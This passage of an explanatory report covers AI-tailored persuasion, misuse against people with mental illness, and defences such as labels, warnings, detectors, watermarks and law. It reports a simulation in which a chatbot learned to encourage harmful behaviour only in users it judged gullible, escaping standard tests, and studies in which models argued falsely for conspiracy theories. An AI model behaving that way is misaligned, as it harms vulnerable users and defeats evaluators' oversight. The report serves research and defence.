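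Suppose 98 of every 100 users approve only of sound advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets two. A model that can tell the groups apart gets all 100. Training favours this last model, even though the extra reward is small.

When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising the others properly. It identified the susceptible users from background descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Standard tests for toxic or flattering replies barely detected the change, because the model behaved well with nearly everyone.

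The experiment shows that the mechanism can work in a simulation, but it doesn't show that any chatbot on the market has learned it. Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users, partly for ethical reasons, and real people give less obvious clues about how susceptible they are.

A chatbot that treats everyone the same can still harm some people more than others. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that a therapist must sometimes challenge a client's account, while a chatbot built to keep people talking tends to agree with them. Agreement does little harm to someone planning a holiday, but it can prolong the distress of someone who believes that nobody likes them.

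*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots on simulated users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. An AI judge found more worrying behaviour in these conversations than in ones with simulated healthy adults who wanted the same kinds of help. Scores were worst for psychosis and mania, and worsened as conversations went on. The simulated users were meant to provoke failures, so the scores do not measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok.

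### Text written as if by someone who is ill

A model can also simulate a vulnerable person. The experts who assessed PsychAdapter nearly always recognised which groups of texts it had generated with a high depression score. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, clinicians rated the realism of 488 exchanges between simulated users and chatbots. They judged that 44% read as genuine, another 36% were broadly plausible and only 1% were clearly artificial. The study simulated users for a good purpose, but the ratings suggest that a deceiver could also produce convincing text.

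An obvious misuse is to join a support group while posing as someone with the illness. Members of such groups talk openly about their problems and tend to trust people who say they have the same illness. A false member could find out who is isolated and then promote a worthless treatment or an investment scam. None of the studies described here documents this in a support group. The nearest documented case is the Zurich experiment, in which accounts on a debating forum posed as a trauma counsellor and as victims of abuse.

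False appeals for help would target kind people, whether or not they are ill. Someone could pose as a person in crisis and ask for money or hours of attention. People were faking illnesses online long before language models existed. A model could make it easier to keep up several such stories at once, but the evidence here shows only that this, too, is conceivable.

The third misuse is false evidence about someone's state of mind. In a custody dispute, for example, a former partner might produce forged messages in which Mara seems too depressed to look after a child. Someone could also forge cheerful messages to hide her distress. The British murder cases in which culprits sent texts in their victims' names show that forged messages can serve as false evidence without AI. Someone could conceivably use a model to fake signs of depression for the same purpose, but these studies don't document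 this.

A forger would still need the messages to appear to come from Mara's phone or account, and a court should not accept a sad diary as a diagnosis. Other people who are ill may be harmed more. If members of a support group start to suspect that despairing posts are fake, they may ignore a real one.

### The comparison that is missing

A search of recent preprints found no trial comparing the effect of tailored text on people with and without a diagnosis. Such a trial would need to estimate

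$$(T_d - G_d) - (T_n - G_n)$$

where $T$ is the effect of a tailored message, $G$ is the effect of a generic one, and the subscripts stand for people with a diagnosis ($d$) and without one ($n$). In an invented example, tailoring raises the share of people persuaded from 10% to 14% among those with depression and from 10% to 12% among everyone else. The extra susceptibility is then two percentage points. Because this is a difference between two differences, detecting it would take about four times as many participants as detecting an overall tailoring effect of the same size.

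Weilnhammer and colleagues compared simulated vulnerable and healthy users, so they measured what chatbots wrote but not its effect on people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion chatbot every day for three weeks or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, but a comparison with word games cannot isolate the effect of tailoring. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) expresses interest in whether lonely people and those with mental-health struggles are more affected.

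Ethics rules make it hard to test directly whether tailored text can exploit mental illness. Researchers would have to recruit people because they were ill, then try to influence some of them through that illness. Telling participants the plan in advance would invalidate the test, and explaining it afterwards might not undo the harm. Researchers usually exclude ill people to protect them, but their studies then don't cover the group that most needs protection outside the laboratory.

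Researchers have found safer ways to study parts of the problem. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues used invented investment funds and food supplements, limited the stakes to small bonuses, and ended with an explanation and a compulsory quiz on it. Gressel and colleagues added keyword alerts, staff who read the conversations twice a day, and rules for stopping and referring people to help. Simulated patients avoid the risk entirely, but *SimAI* (2026), which describes a system for training clinicians and testing chatbots, warns that a realistic simulation may not work the way a real patient's mind does.

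Researchers could also run a trial using messages that would benefit the reader. With clinical supervision, they could send people with and without depression either a generic or a tailored reminder to attend a medical appointment, and count how many attended. They would learn whether depression changes how people respond to tailoring, although people might respond differently to a message meant to exploit them.

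## Labels, warnings, detection and limits built into models

Johannes Eichstaedt, one of PsychAdapter's developers, told Stanford HAI that it is "absolutely critical" to label text generated for specific audiences or psychological profiles as AI-generated. Such labels are a form of *disclosure*, which means telling readers that AI made a text, that someone tailored it to them, or both. Readers may want to know this even if it doesn't change what they think of the text. But a label protects them from manipulation only if it makes the text less persuasive, and in most experiments it hasn't.

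### Labels

Matz and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of disclosure in their larger study of iPhone adverts. They randomly assigned 471 people to three groups. One group saw the adverts with no disclosure, another was told that GPT-3 had written them, and the third was also told that the researchers had asked GPT-3 to write for different personalities. The matching effect did not differ significantly between the groups.

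This does not show that disclosure had no effect, because the study was too small to tell. Across all three groups, the matching effect for extraversion was 0.29, with a standard error (the typical size of chance error) of about 0.054. Each group had only about a third of the people, so a comparison between two groups has a much larger standard error:

$$0.054 \times \sqrt{3} \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.13$$

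If disclosure had cut the matching effect in half, the true difference would have been about 0.15, barely more than one standard error. A study of this size would detect that only about one time in five.

Larger studies give firmer evidence about labels that mention only AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Nearly everyone believed the AI label, but it changed the effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.73 points to a gain of 1.96,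 so the label probably removed less than a fifth of the effect.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a label in conversation. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and to hide that aim.

| What people saw | Average rise in support, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
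| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The researchers used an *equivalence test* to show that the plain label made little difference. They decided in advance that an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. The whole interval for the label's effect, from −1.97 to 2.08, fell inside those limits.

The label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of them in every group, including the one without a label, said so afterwards. Readers of a letter from an invented nurse, by contrast, think a person wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a label might reduce the influence of a personal, human-sounding message more than that of the factual ones they tested. That seems likely for the nurse's letter, which depends partly on readers believing she exists, but neither experiment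 tested an invented identity.

The fuller disclosure halved the chatbot's effect. It stated which position the chatbot would argue for, what method it would use and that it had been instructed to hide its aim, but the experiment can't show how much each detail contributed. The disclosure also made people think worse of the campaign and favour stronger penalties against it, which gives campaigns a reason to leave such details out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. A binding rule would still not get fraudsters to disclose the instructions behind a fake romance.

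### Warnings

A platform or browser could warn readers without the sender's help. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested such warnings on British adults who scored high or low in openness. Each participant rated 15 real political adverts, ten that matched their openness and five that did not. A popup covered five of the matched adverts until the participant closed it. In the later two studies, the popup warned that the advert seemed to suit the participant's tastes, probably because of psychological microtargeting.

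| Average persuasiveness rating, from 1 to 5 | Study 1 (666 people) | Study 2a (432 people) | Study 2b (669 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched adverts | 2.47 | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Matched adverts | 2.68 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| Matched adverts with a warning | 2.66 | 2.71 | 2.76 |

The matched adverts kept most of their advantage when the popup warning was shown. Carrella and colleagues call the popup's effect practically equivalent to zero, but they counted any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, which is generous when the whole advantage was only 0.15 to 0.22 points. In Study 2b, the interval for the popup's effect includes a reduction of 0.115 points, about two thirds of the advantage in that study. Judging by a rough average of the three studies, weighted towards the more precise ones, the warning appears to have removed about a quarter of the advantage. This would make it a weak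 safeguard, but possibly still of some use.

The popup may have failed partly because it sounded like a recommendation. Someone told that an advert suits their tastes could reasonably take that as a reason to read it. Participants in the later studies also knew that the information about them came from a questionnaire they had filled in, which may have bothered them less than secret profiling would. A real warning system would also need Mara's personality scores to warn her about adverts that match them, and would become one more place from which someone could steal the scores.

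Warnings about the persuader's motives have worked better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans each discussed a political issue with a chatbot that tried to change their view. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that companies or users can instruct chatbots to persuade, and that a chatbot may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Naming the side the chatbot would take added no clear benefit. People's general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

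This result and the one for the fuller disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggest that people resist more when they learn that someone is trying to persuade them than when they learn only that the text came from AI or suits their tastes. The comparison is loose, because Carrella and colleagues measured ratings of short adverts, while the other two teams measured opinions after a conversation.

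Warnings do not always reduce a chatbot's influence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping chatbot that steered people toward particular products. Warning shoppers and marking those products as "Sponsored" lowered the persuasion rate by 5.7 percentage points, to 55.5%, which was not a significant change. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) covers chatbots that flatter the user. Detailed warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reliably make them less likely to follow its advice. One suggested reason is that people believe flattery works on others but doubt it works on them. Warnings may be especially ineffective for people who enjoy a companion chatbot's praise.

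None of these conversation experiments compared tailored messages with generic ones, so a warning that halves persuasion may leave the advantage of tailoring intact. Suppose a generic message moves opinion by 10 points and a tailored one by 12. If a warning takes 5 points off each, the tailored message still moves opinion 2 points more. A warning may also weaken good arguments as much as bad ones. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their participants became better at telling the two apart.

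### Automatic detection

If the sender won't label a text, a platform has to work out whether AI wrote it. Some detectors calculate how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to choose likelier words than people do. Others learn from large collections of human and AI writing. Both kinds need enough text to find a pattern, and a forum comment or a message from "Mara" may contain only a sentence or two.

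Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested how well detectors identify AI text when texts are only 50 words long. They set each detector to wrongly flag about 1% of ordinary human texts. On the short texts, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR's seemed to improve from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the short human texts. Binoculars performed about equally well at every length.

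In a forum with 1,000 short comments, 50 of them written by AI, Fast-DetectGPT would flag about 16 of the AI comments and 10 of the human ones. More than a third of the comments it flagged would be human, and it would miss most of the AI comments. RADAR would wrongly flag about 580 human comments.

Imitations of particular users are even harder to detect. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had two open-weight models write Reddit and Telegram posts in the style of real users. The models worked from a description of each user and, in half the cases, the user's earlier posts. The researchers scored each detector by how often it rated a random AI post as more AI-like than a random human one. Guessing would score 50%.

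| Detector | Imitations of real users | Posts by real AI-run Twitter accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Five existing approaches | 60% to 70% | 54% to 62% |
| Three language models trained on the imitations | 96% to 97% | 71% to 72% |

The trained detectors were excellent on text like their training data and much worse on posts from accounts that people had actually run. Real operators use different models, instructions and subjects, and they can change them once a detector starts to work. A platform does have the advantage of being able to combine evidence from all of an account's posts.

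Imitating a chosen writer can reverse a detector's result. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) reports that many detectors are built on the assumption that human writing is more varied than AI writing, but that AI text imitating an individual can be more varied than that person's own writing. A detector that relies on variety will then rate the imitation as more human than the real person's work. Trait-conditioned text might cause the same problem, since it is meant to avoid the average voice that detectors look for.

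### How a watermark works

A watermark makes detection easier by hiding a statistical signal in the text as the model writes it. In a common method, before each new word, a program uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the model's vocabulary into two halves, which researchers call green and red. The program then slightly raises the scores of the green words.

Suppose Mara's diary entry has reached "I took the library book back", and green words together have a 50% chance of coming next. If the program triples their odds, that chance rises to 75%. "Early" may become likelier than "yesterday", but either makes a natural sentence, so a reader notices nothing. Anyone with the key can recreate the divisions and count the green words. In unmarked text about half the words will be green, so the evidence for a watermark is

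$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

where $n$ is the number of words and $g$ the number of green ones. Mara's whole entry has about 40 words. If 30 are green, then

$$z = \frac{30 - 20}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 3.2$$

and only about one unmarked text in 900 would have that many green words by chance. A 12-word text message with the same proportion, nine green words, gives a $z$ of only 1.7, and about one unmarked message in 14 would do as well. Watermarks therefore also work badly on very short texts. They are weaker, too, where only one word makes sense, because the program has no real choice to influence.

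The writer profile does not affect this count, which is an advantage over detectors that look for a typical AI style. But the program adds the watermark when it picks words, after the model has calculated their scores. A company that runs its own model can enforce that step, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out.

Developers can instead train a model so that its parameters produce the watermark, but further training gradually weakens it. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that its method detected 70% of marked texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, while wrongly flagging 5% of unmarked texts. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) compares three methods after 1,000 steps, with false alarms limited to 1%. A standard method detected 17% to 19% of marked texts, another 37% to 39%, and the paper's own 60% to 66%. *MarkTune* (2025) makes a stronger claim, describing its watermark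 as very robust both to editing and to tampering with the model.

A user might remove such a watermark without meaning to. In *WoE Wrote It?*, fine-tuning on ordinary internet text weakened the watermarks, and Vu and colleagues also used ordinary text, from tweets and blog posts, to train PsychAdapter's added parameters. Nobody in these studies tested a personality adapter on a watermarked model, but it could plausibly have the same effect. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote a text, and finding one doesn't show misuse, since a real nurse may have asked a chatbot to draft her letter.

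### Accuracy rules and refusals

A company can also limit what its model will write. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested such limits in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. The table shows the results when the researchers told the model to argue for the theory.

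| Model | Change in belief, out of 100 | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it nearly two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, while it remained about as effective at arguing against them. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not promote the theory, often because it began to present the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of its usual effect.

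The last four models in the table were explicitly allowed to invent evidence, and three of them usually took the assigned side. The fourth, GPT-5.2, did so in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 63% and refused in 16%, without any added instruction to be accurate. A capable model can therefore have this limit built in. That matters because a misuser who controls the model's instructions would leave out an instruction to be accurate.

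Corrections worked well when people got them. In the experiment with the altered GPT-4o, people who had a second conversation rebutting the false claims ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the researchers knew whom they had misled and what the model had told them, while a platform that finds a covert campaign months later may not know either of these things.

An accuracy rule also misses misleading arguments made of true statements. Costello and colleagues found that promoting a theory still raised belief by about five points in the quarter of the accuracy experiment's conversations with the most accurate claims. The model could choose suggestive facts and omit the context that made them harmless, which checking each sentence would not catch.

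Tailoring that exploits a weakness can also pass a fact check. If someone tries to sell Mara an alarm system by sending her, late at night, a true report of a local burglary, a model that checks only facts will find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, it would need information about who the message was for, why the sender chose that fact and when they planned to send it.

False identities are a different problem because a model can check the attendance figures in the nurse's letter but has no practical way to check whether the person asking for it is a nurse. Refusing every request to write in an invented voice would also block fiction and the simulated depressed patients that trainers need. A model could ask about the purpose, but it would depend on an honest answer, and the Zurich researchers were not honest with their model about consent.

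### Limits on profile data

A company could rely less on users' honesty by restricting the information its model can use. It could, for example, keep inferred personality scores and signs of mental illness out of a chatbot's stored memory, or stop advertisers from using them, while still letting people ask for simpler language. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model used background descriptions to find the users who would approve of harmful encouragement, which suggests one benefit of such restrictions.

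Such a rule would probably protect privacy more than it would limit political persuasion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, personal information added little to a conversation's effect, so removing it would leave most of the effect. People also reveal a lot as they talk. Mara might mention that she can't sleep, and a chatbot that ignored this to comply with the rule could give her worse advice. The rule would have to restrict what information the company keeps and how it uses it, and it still wouldn't stop someone from pasting her posts into an open-weight model.

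### Whether to publish the tools

Companies' rules have little force once a tool is public, as PsychAdapter is. Its download page lists an OpenRAIL licence, which generally allows free use but forbids certain harmful uses. Such a licence may deter a company that fears being sued but won't stop an anonymous fraudster.

The case for releasing models, data and code openly is that other researchers can check the work and use it to build defences. Li and colleagues trained the models that generated their personality dialogues on an earlier dataset from Vu's group, then released their own data and code. Trokhymovych and colleagues used open-weight models to imitate real people in order to train their detectors. Open models also let a clinic run simulated patients on its own computers, without sending sensitive material to an outside company.

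The main argument for restriction is that nobody can undo a release. A developer worried about misuse could publish the method and results but share the trained model files only with researchers who explain what they need them for. That would slow misuse but also exclude some honest researchers, particularly those outside well-known universities.

Whether to restrict a release depends mostly on how much it adds to what people can already do. PsychAdapter's Big Five files probably add little, so restricting them would have prevented little harm. The argument for restriction would be much stronger for an adapter trained to imitate a particular ethnic group, or for a system that finds vulnerable people and adjusts its messages until they respond. Few honest users would need either one as a ready-made download.

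### Authentication and traceability

People can check who sent a message instead of trying to prove that AI wrote it. A *digital signature* allows this with a pair of keys. Mara's phone uses a private key to calculate a code from each message, and her sister's phone uses the matching public key to check it. If a forger changes the message, or writes a new one without the private key, the check fails. The check works equally well regardless of the message's length or how closely the forger copies Mara's style.

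The check doesn't protect Mara's sister if the forger has Mara's unlocked phone, and it doesn't show whether a message is true. It also doesn't help a victim of a romance scam, who has never met the real owner of the account. If Mara's sister gets an unexpected request for money, she would do better to call Mara on a number she already has.

Detecting fifty letters from invented residents requires a different check. A council could ask contributors to prove that they live in the area, and a forum could limit each person to one account. Ideally, an outside service would confirm that someone is a real, unique person without giving the forum their name. Such checks would make it more expensive to invent a crowd, though someone could still pay real people to lend their accounts. They would also put off people with good reasons for staying anonymous, such as members of a support group for depression,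 and could exclude people without the right documents.

*Traceability* means being able to follow a text back to the model or account that produced it. Gallegos and colleagues mention watermarks as one way to do this. Another is for a company to store what its model writes and search for close matches when someone reports a suspicious text. Shill and Nandi credit this idea to Krishna and colleagues. A search could help an investigator link fifty letters to one customer, even after light editing. But the company would have to keep a searchable record of private conversations, including those in which people discuss their mental health. The search would also miss anything written with an open-weight model on someone's own computer.

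## Laws and company rules

Laws and company policies rarely mention personality. They usually depend on whether the sender lied, what data the sender used, whether the message was political and how much harm it did. The European Union has the most detailed rules. In July 2026 it postponed some parts of its AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but the parts most relevant here now apply.

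| European rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 |
| Limits on targeting political adverts | 10 October 2025 |
| AI Act duties to identify chatbots and label some AI text | 2 August 2026 |
| Hidden marks in AI output, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

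### The European bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the AI Act contains two bans that could cover tailored messages. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions for the first ban, on manipulation, and a case has to meet all four. The guidelines don't bind courts, but regulators will probably follow them.

First, someone has to put an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. This covers the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. People who use AI for purely personal reasons have no duties as deployers, but the Commission does not count crime as a personal activity, even when the criminal gains no money.

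Second, the system has to use a technique that is subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative". One of the Commission's examples is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data and causes significant harm. Despite the word "purposefully", no person has to intend the manipulation, so a chatbot that learned in training to exploit susceptible users, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation, could qualify. The ban doesn't cover behaviour that is only incidental if the provider took suitable precautions.

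The third condition is that the technique aims to distort people's behaviour substantially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Regulators normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but for highly personalised manipulation they can consider the effect on the individual. They can act before the effect occurs if it is reasonably likely.

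This is hard to apply to the experimental evidence. If a tailored advert wins over two more people in every hundred than a generic one, the average reader's decision hasn't changed, and nobody can tell which two people were affected. The company's tests could show that the advert works without showing that it impaired anyone's judgement.

Finally, the distorted behaviour has to cause significant harm to the reader or someone else, or be reasonably likely to. The Act doesn't define "significant", so the Commission suggests looking at how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, whether it builds up over time and how vulnerable the people affected are. Suicide or serious financial loss would qualify, but greater engagement with a companion chatbot would not if it doesn't involve unhealthy dependence. It would therefore be hard to apply the ban to De Freitas and colleagues' chatbot, which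 kept people for an extra minute or so by manipulating them when they said goodbye, unless this formed part of a more damaging pattern.

Covert political persuasion may also fall outside it. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harms as the main ones, and says that damage to society can compound them. A voter who changes sides after a manipulative conversation has not obviously suffered any of these harms.

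The second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a substantial distortion of behaviour and significant harm. But regulators don't have to show that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, because the Act treats people in these groups as less able to protect themselves.

Mara's neuroticism would not qualify her for protection under this ban, since it is neither an illness nor a disability. Long-lasting depression might count, because the definition of disability includes long-term mental impairments, but a week of low mood would not. The Commission also excludes loneliness, on the grounds that anyone can experience it. Exploiting lonely people could still break the first ban.

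A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans also apply to providers of open-source systems. The Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to guard against foreseeable misuse as far as is feasible and proportionate.

### What has to be labelled

Article 50 of the Act sets out the disclosure duties. The Commission approved guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026, but the guidelines were to apply only after formal adoption in every language.

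The translations were online by early November. According to the European Commission's page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the guidelines have been adopted.

Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks in AI output. Deployers must label AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a competent person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says the Commission reads "public interest" broadly but excludes fiction, product descriptions and chatbot replies that only the user sees. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

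The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act does not require watermarks on text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The exemption is reasonable because watermarks work poorly on short texts, but it leaves a large gap in the marking duty, since it covers most forum comments and nearly every text message. Longer texts will not be easy for the public to check either, because the code gives only specialists access to less reliable tools, such as watermark detectors for text, as the law firm PLMJ notes.

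Mara can't tell from any of these labels that a message was tailored to her. The closest duty is that deployers of emotion recognition systems must tell people when one is operating. But the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a face or a heartbeat. The headset experiment that gave a chatbot people's heart rates would probably qualify, while a chatbot that infers sadness from someone's words would not.

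### Political adverts and personal data

The EU's political advertising regulation, 2024/900, restricts targeting more directly and does not require proof of harm. Anyone who uses personal data to target a political advert online must have collected the data from the person it describes and obtained their explicit consent to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, the sender cannot profile people using sensitive data such as their health, religion or political opinions. The advert must also show who sponsored it and whether it was targeted.

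In the EU, a campaign cannot lawfully buy a list of inferred personality scores and use it to choose who sees which advert. This rule covers paid adverts and organised campaigns, but not political opinions people express in a personal capacity. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising on their services in the EU, which removed the easiest route for such targeting but also for ordinary campaigning.

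For other messages, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the main limits. It defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their health, interests or behaviour. A neuroticism score inferred from Mara's posts is personal data even if it is wrong. A company must have a legal basis for calculating it, tell her about it and stop using it for direct marketing if she objects.

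Health data has stronger protection. A company needs explicit consent to use it, with narrow exceptions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information can count as sensitive even when it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, so a depression score would probably qualify. Neuroticism is less clear because it is a normal trait, but a company that used it to find people with anxiety disorders would have a weak case for treating it as ordinary data. The Digital Services Act also forbids online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with sensitive data.

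These rules may change. A proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### The United States and China

American law restricts lies told for money much more firmly than it restricts persuasion. The federal wire fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception over electronic communications, with up to 20 years in prison. It applies to a romance scam whether a person or a model wrote it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against deceptive business practices. Its 2024 impersonation rule covers people who pose as a business or government agency. The FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, but the version adopted in 2024 did not include this.

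State laws fill some of the gaps. California makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. That could cover a message forged in Mara's name, but not a letter from an invented nurse. California's bot law forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive people into a purchase or to influence their vote. It applies only to accounts that run almost entirely without a person, so someone who posts a model's comments by hand is probably not covered.

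Newer state laws deal with chatbots that people confide in. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's law followed in January 2026. It gives minors extra protection and lets people who are harmed sue. Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots comes closest to banning emotional tailoring, because it bars companies, with few exceptions, from using what someone tells such a chatbot to choose an advert for them or to customise how the advert appears.

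The First Amendment would make a general ban on tailored persuasion very hard to defend. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescription records to tailor sales pitches without the doctors' consent. The Court indicated that a broad privacy law that did not single out marketing would be easier to defend. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court held that a lie does not lose protection just because it is false, although states can still punish fraud. Political speech, including anonymous speech, has even stronger protection. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on free-speech grounds.

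In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would forbid humanlike chatbots from manipulating users' emotions or setting "emotional traps" that lead them into unreasonable decisions. Companion services would also have to let people leave easily, which would rule out the farewell messages pressing users to stay that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. The draft did not require proof of significant harm, so it could cover minor manipulation that European law permits, but its vague terms would also give officials a lot of discretion.

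### What the companies forbid

The four large American developers all prohibit fraud and deceptive impersonation. They differ more in their rules on politics and in whether they treat persuasion as a danger to assess before releasing a model.

| Company | Rules for users | Persuasion in the company's safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Since October 2025, a single policy has banned impersonation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and political campaigning and lobbying | Removed from the tracked risks in April 2025 |
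| Anthropic | In September 2025, it replaced a broad ban on campaign content with narrower bans on deception and voter targeting | No threshold in the 2025 versions |
| Google | Its policy of December 2024 bans impersonation and false claims of human authorship when meant to deceive, but not political persuasion in general | Threshold for harmful manipulation added in September 2025 |
| Meta | The licence for its Llama models bans impersonation without consent, passing off output as human and creating fake engagement | Not among the risks in the February 2025 framework |

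OpenAI's rule on vulnerability is broader than the AI Act's because it is not limited to age, disability or social and economic situation, and it applies even without significant harm. Anthropic's narrower political rule allows a campaigner to draft an honest speech but not to target individual voters. This fits the concern about profiles better than a blanket ban, though the experiments suggest that a generic conversation can be nearly as persuasive as a personalised one.

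OpenAI's original framework, from 2023, rated models on how persuasive they were. When OpenAI dropped this category, it said it would handle the risk through its usage policies and by investigating misuse. A usage policy lets a company close an account after someone breaks the rules, whereas Google's safety framework has a threshold that can require safeguards before release. That threshold covers only models that could systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm on a large scale, which is far greater harm than a single forged letter would cause.

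The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation, including personalised targeting, among four risks that developers of the most advanced models have to assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta declined to sign, but it still has to meet the AI Act's underlying duties by other means.

### An advert labelled as tailored

Suppose an alarm company infers from Mara's posts that she is high in neuroticism. It sends her an entirely true advert about burglaries, with a label stating that AI wrote it to suit her personality.

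In the EU, the GDPR is the rule most likely to apply. The alarm company is responsible because it decided to profile Mara, and any firm that sold it the scores also has duties. The label goes further than the AI Act requires, since ordinary advertising copy is not public-interest text, but it doesn't make the profiling lawful. The Act's ban on manipulation would be difficult to apply unless the advert did more than worry her, for example by pushing her into a ruinous contract. The case against the advert would be much simpler if it were for a political party, because the party would not have collected the data from Mara with her explicit consent. In the United States, a truthful advert of this kind would usually be legal.

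The regulator would first have to find evidence that the company used a profile. Mara's advert wouldn't reveal whether the company had aimed it at anxious people or at people in her street, and even the label doesn't show which data the company used. The company could also have chosen its audience by a page they liked, as Matz and colleagues did in 2017, without storing a score under anyone's name. Investigators would need the company's instructions to the model, its audience settings and the other versions of the advert.

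### A false sufferer in a support group

A seller joins an online group for people with depression, posing as a member, and uses a model to write posts claiming that a worthless supplement cured their own depression.

Consumer law handles this case better than the AI Act does. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from posing as consumers and from falsely claiming that a product cures an illness, and neither ban requires proof of significant harm. The AI Act's bans could also apply if members lost a lot of money or stopped effective treatment. In the United States, the seller could face wire fraud charges or FTC action. In each case the seller is responsible, not the group's moderators. The model's provider would be responsible only if it had failed to take reasonable precautions.

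The law is much weaker if the false sufferer sells nothing and only wants company or attention. In the United States, inventing an illness is not in itself a crime. In the EU, the posts would probably not need to be labelled as AI-generated, because they are not published to inform the public, but the provider of a fully automated account has to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI. Where no law applies, the group's own rules may be the only practical remedy.

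Proving the fraud requires identifying the seller and showing that the illness is invented. Payments may reveal the seller's identity, but disproving the illness could mean demanding medical records from someone who turns out to be ill. It is hard to establish whether AI wrote posts of this length, and the fraud charge doesn't depend on it.

### A public adapter and an anonymous group

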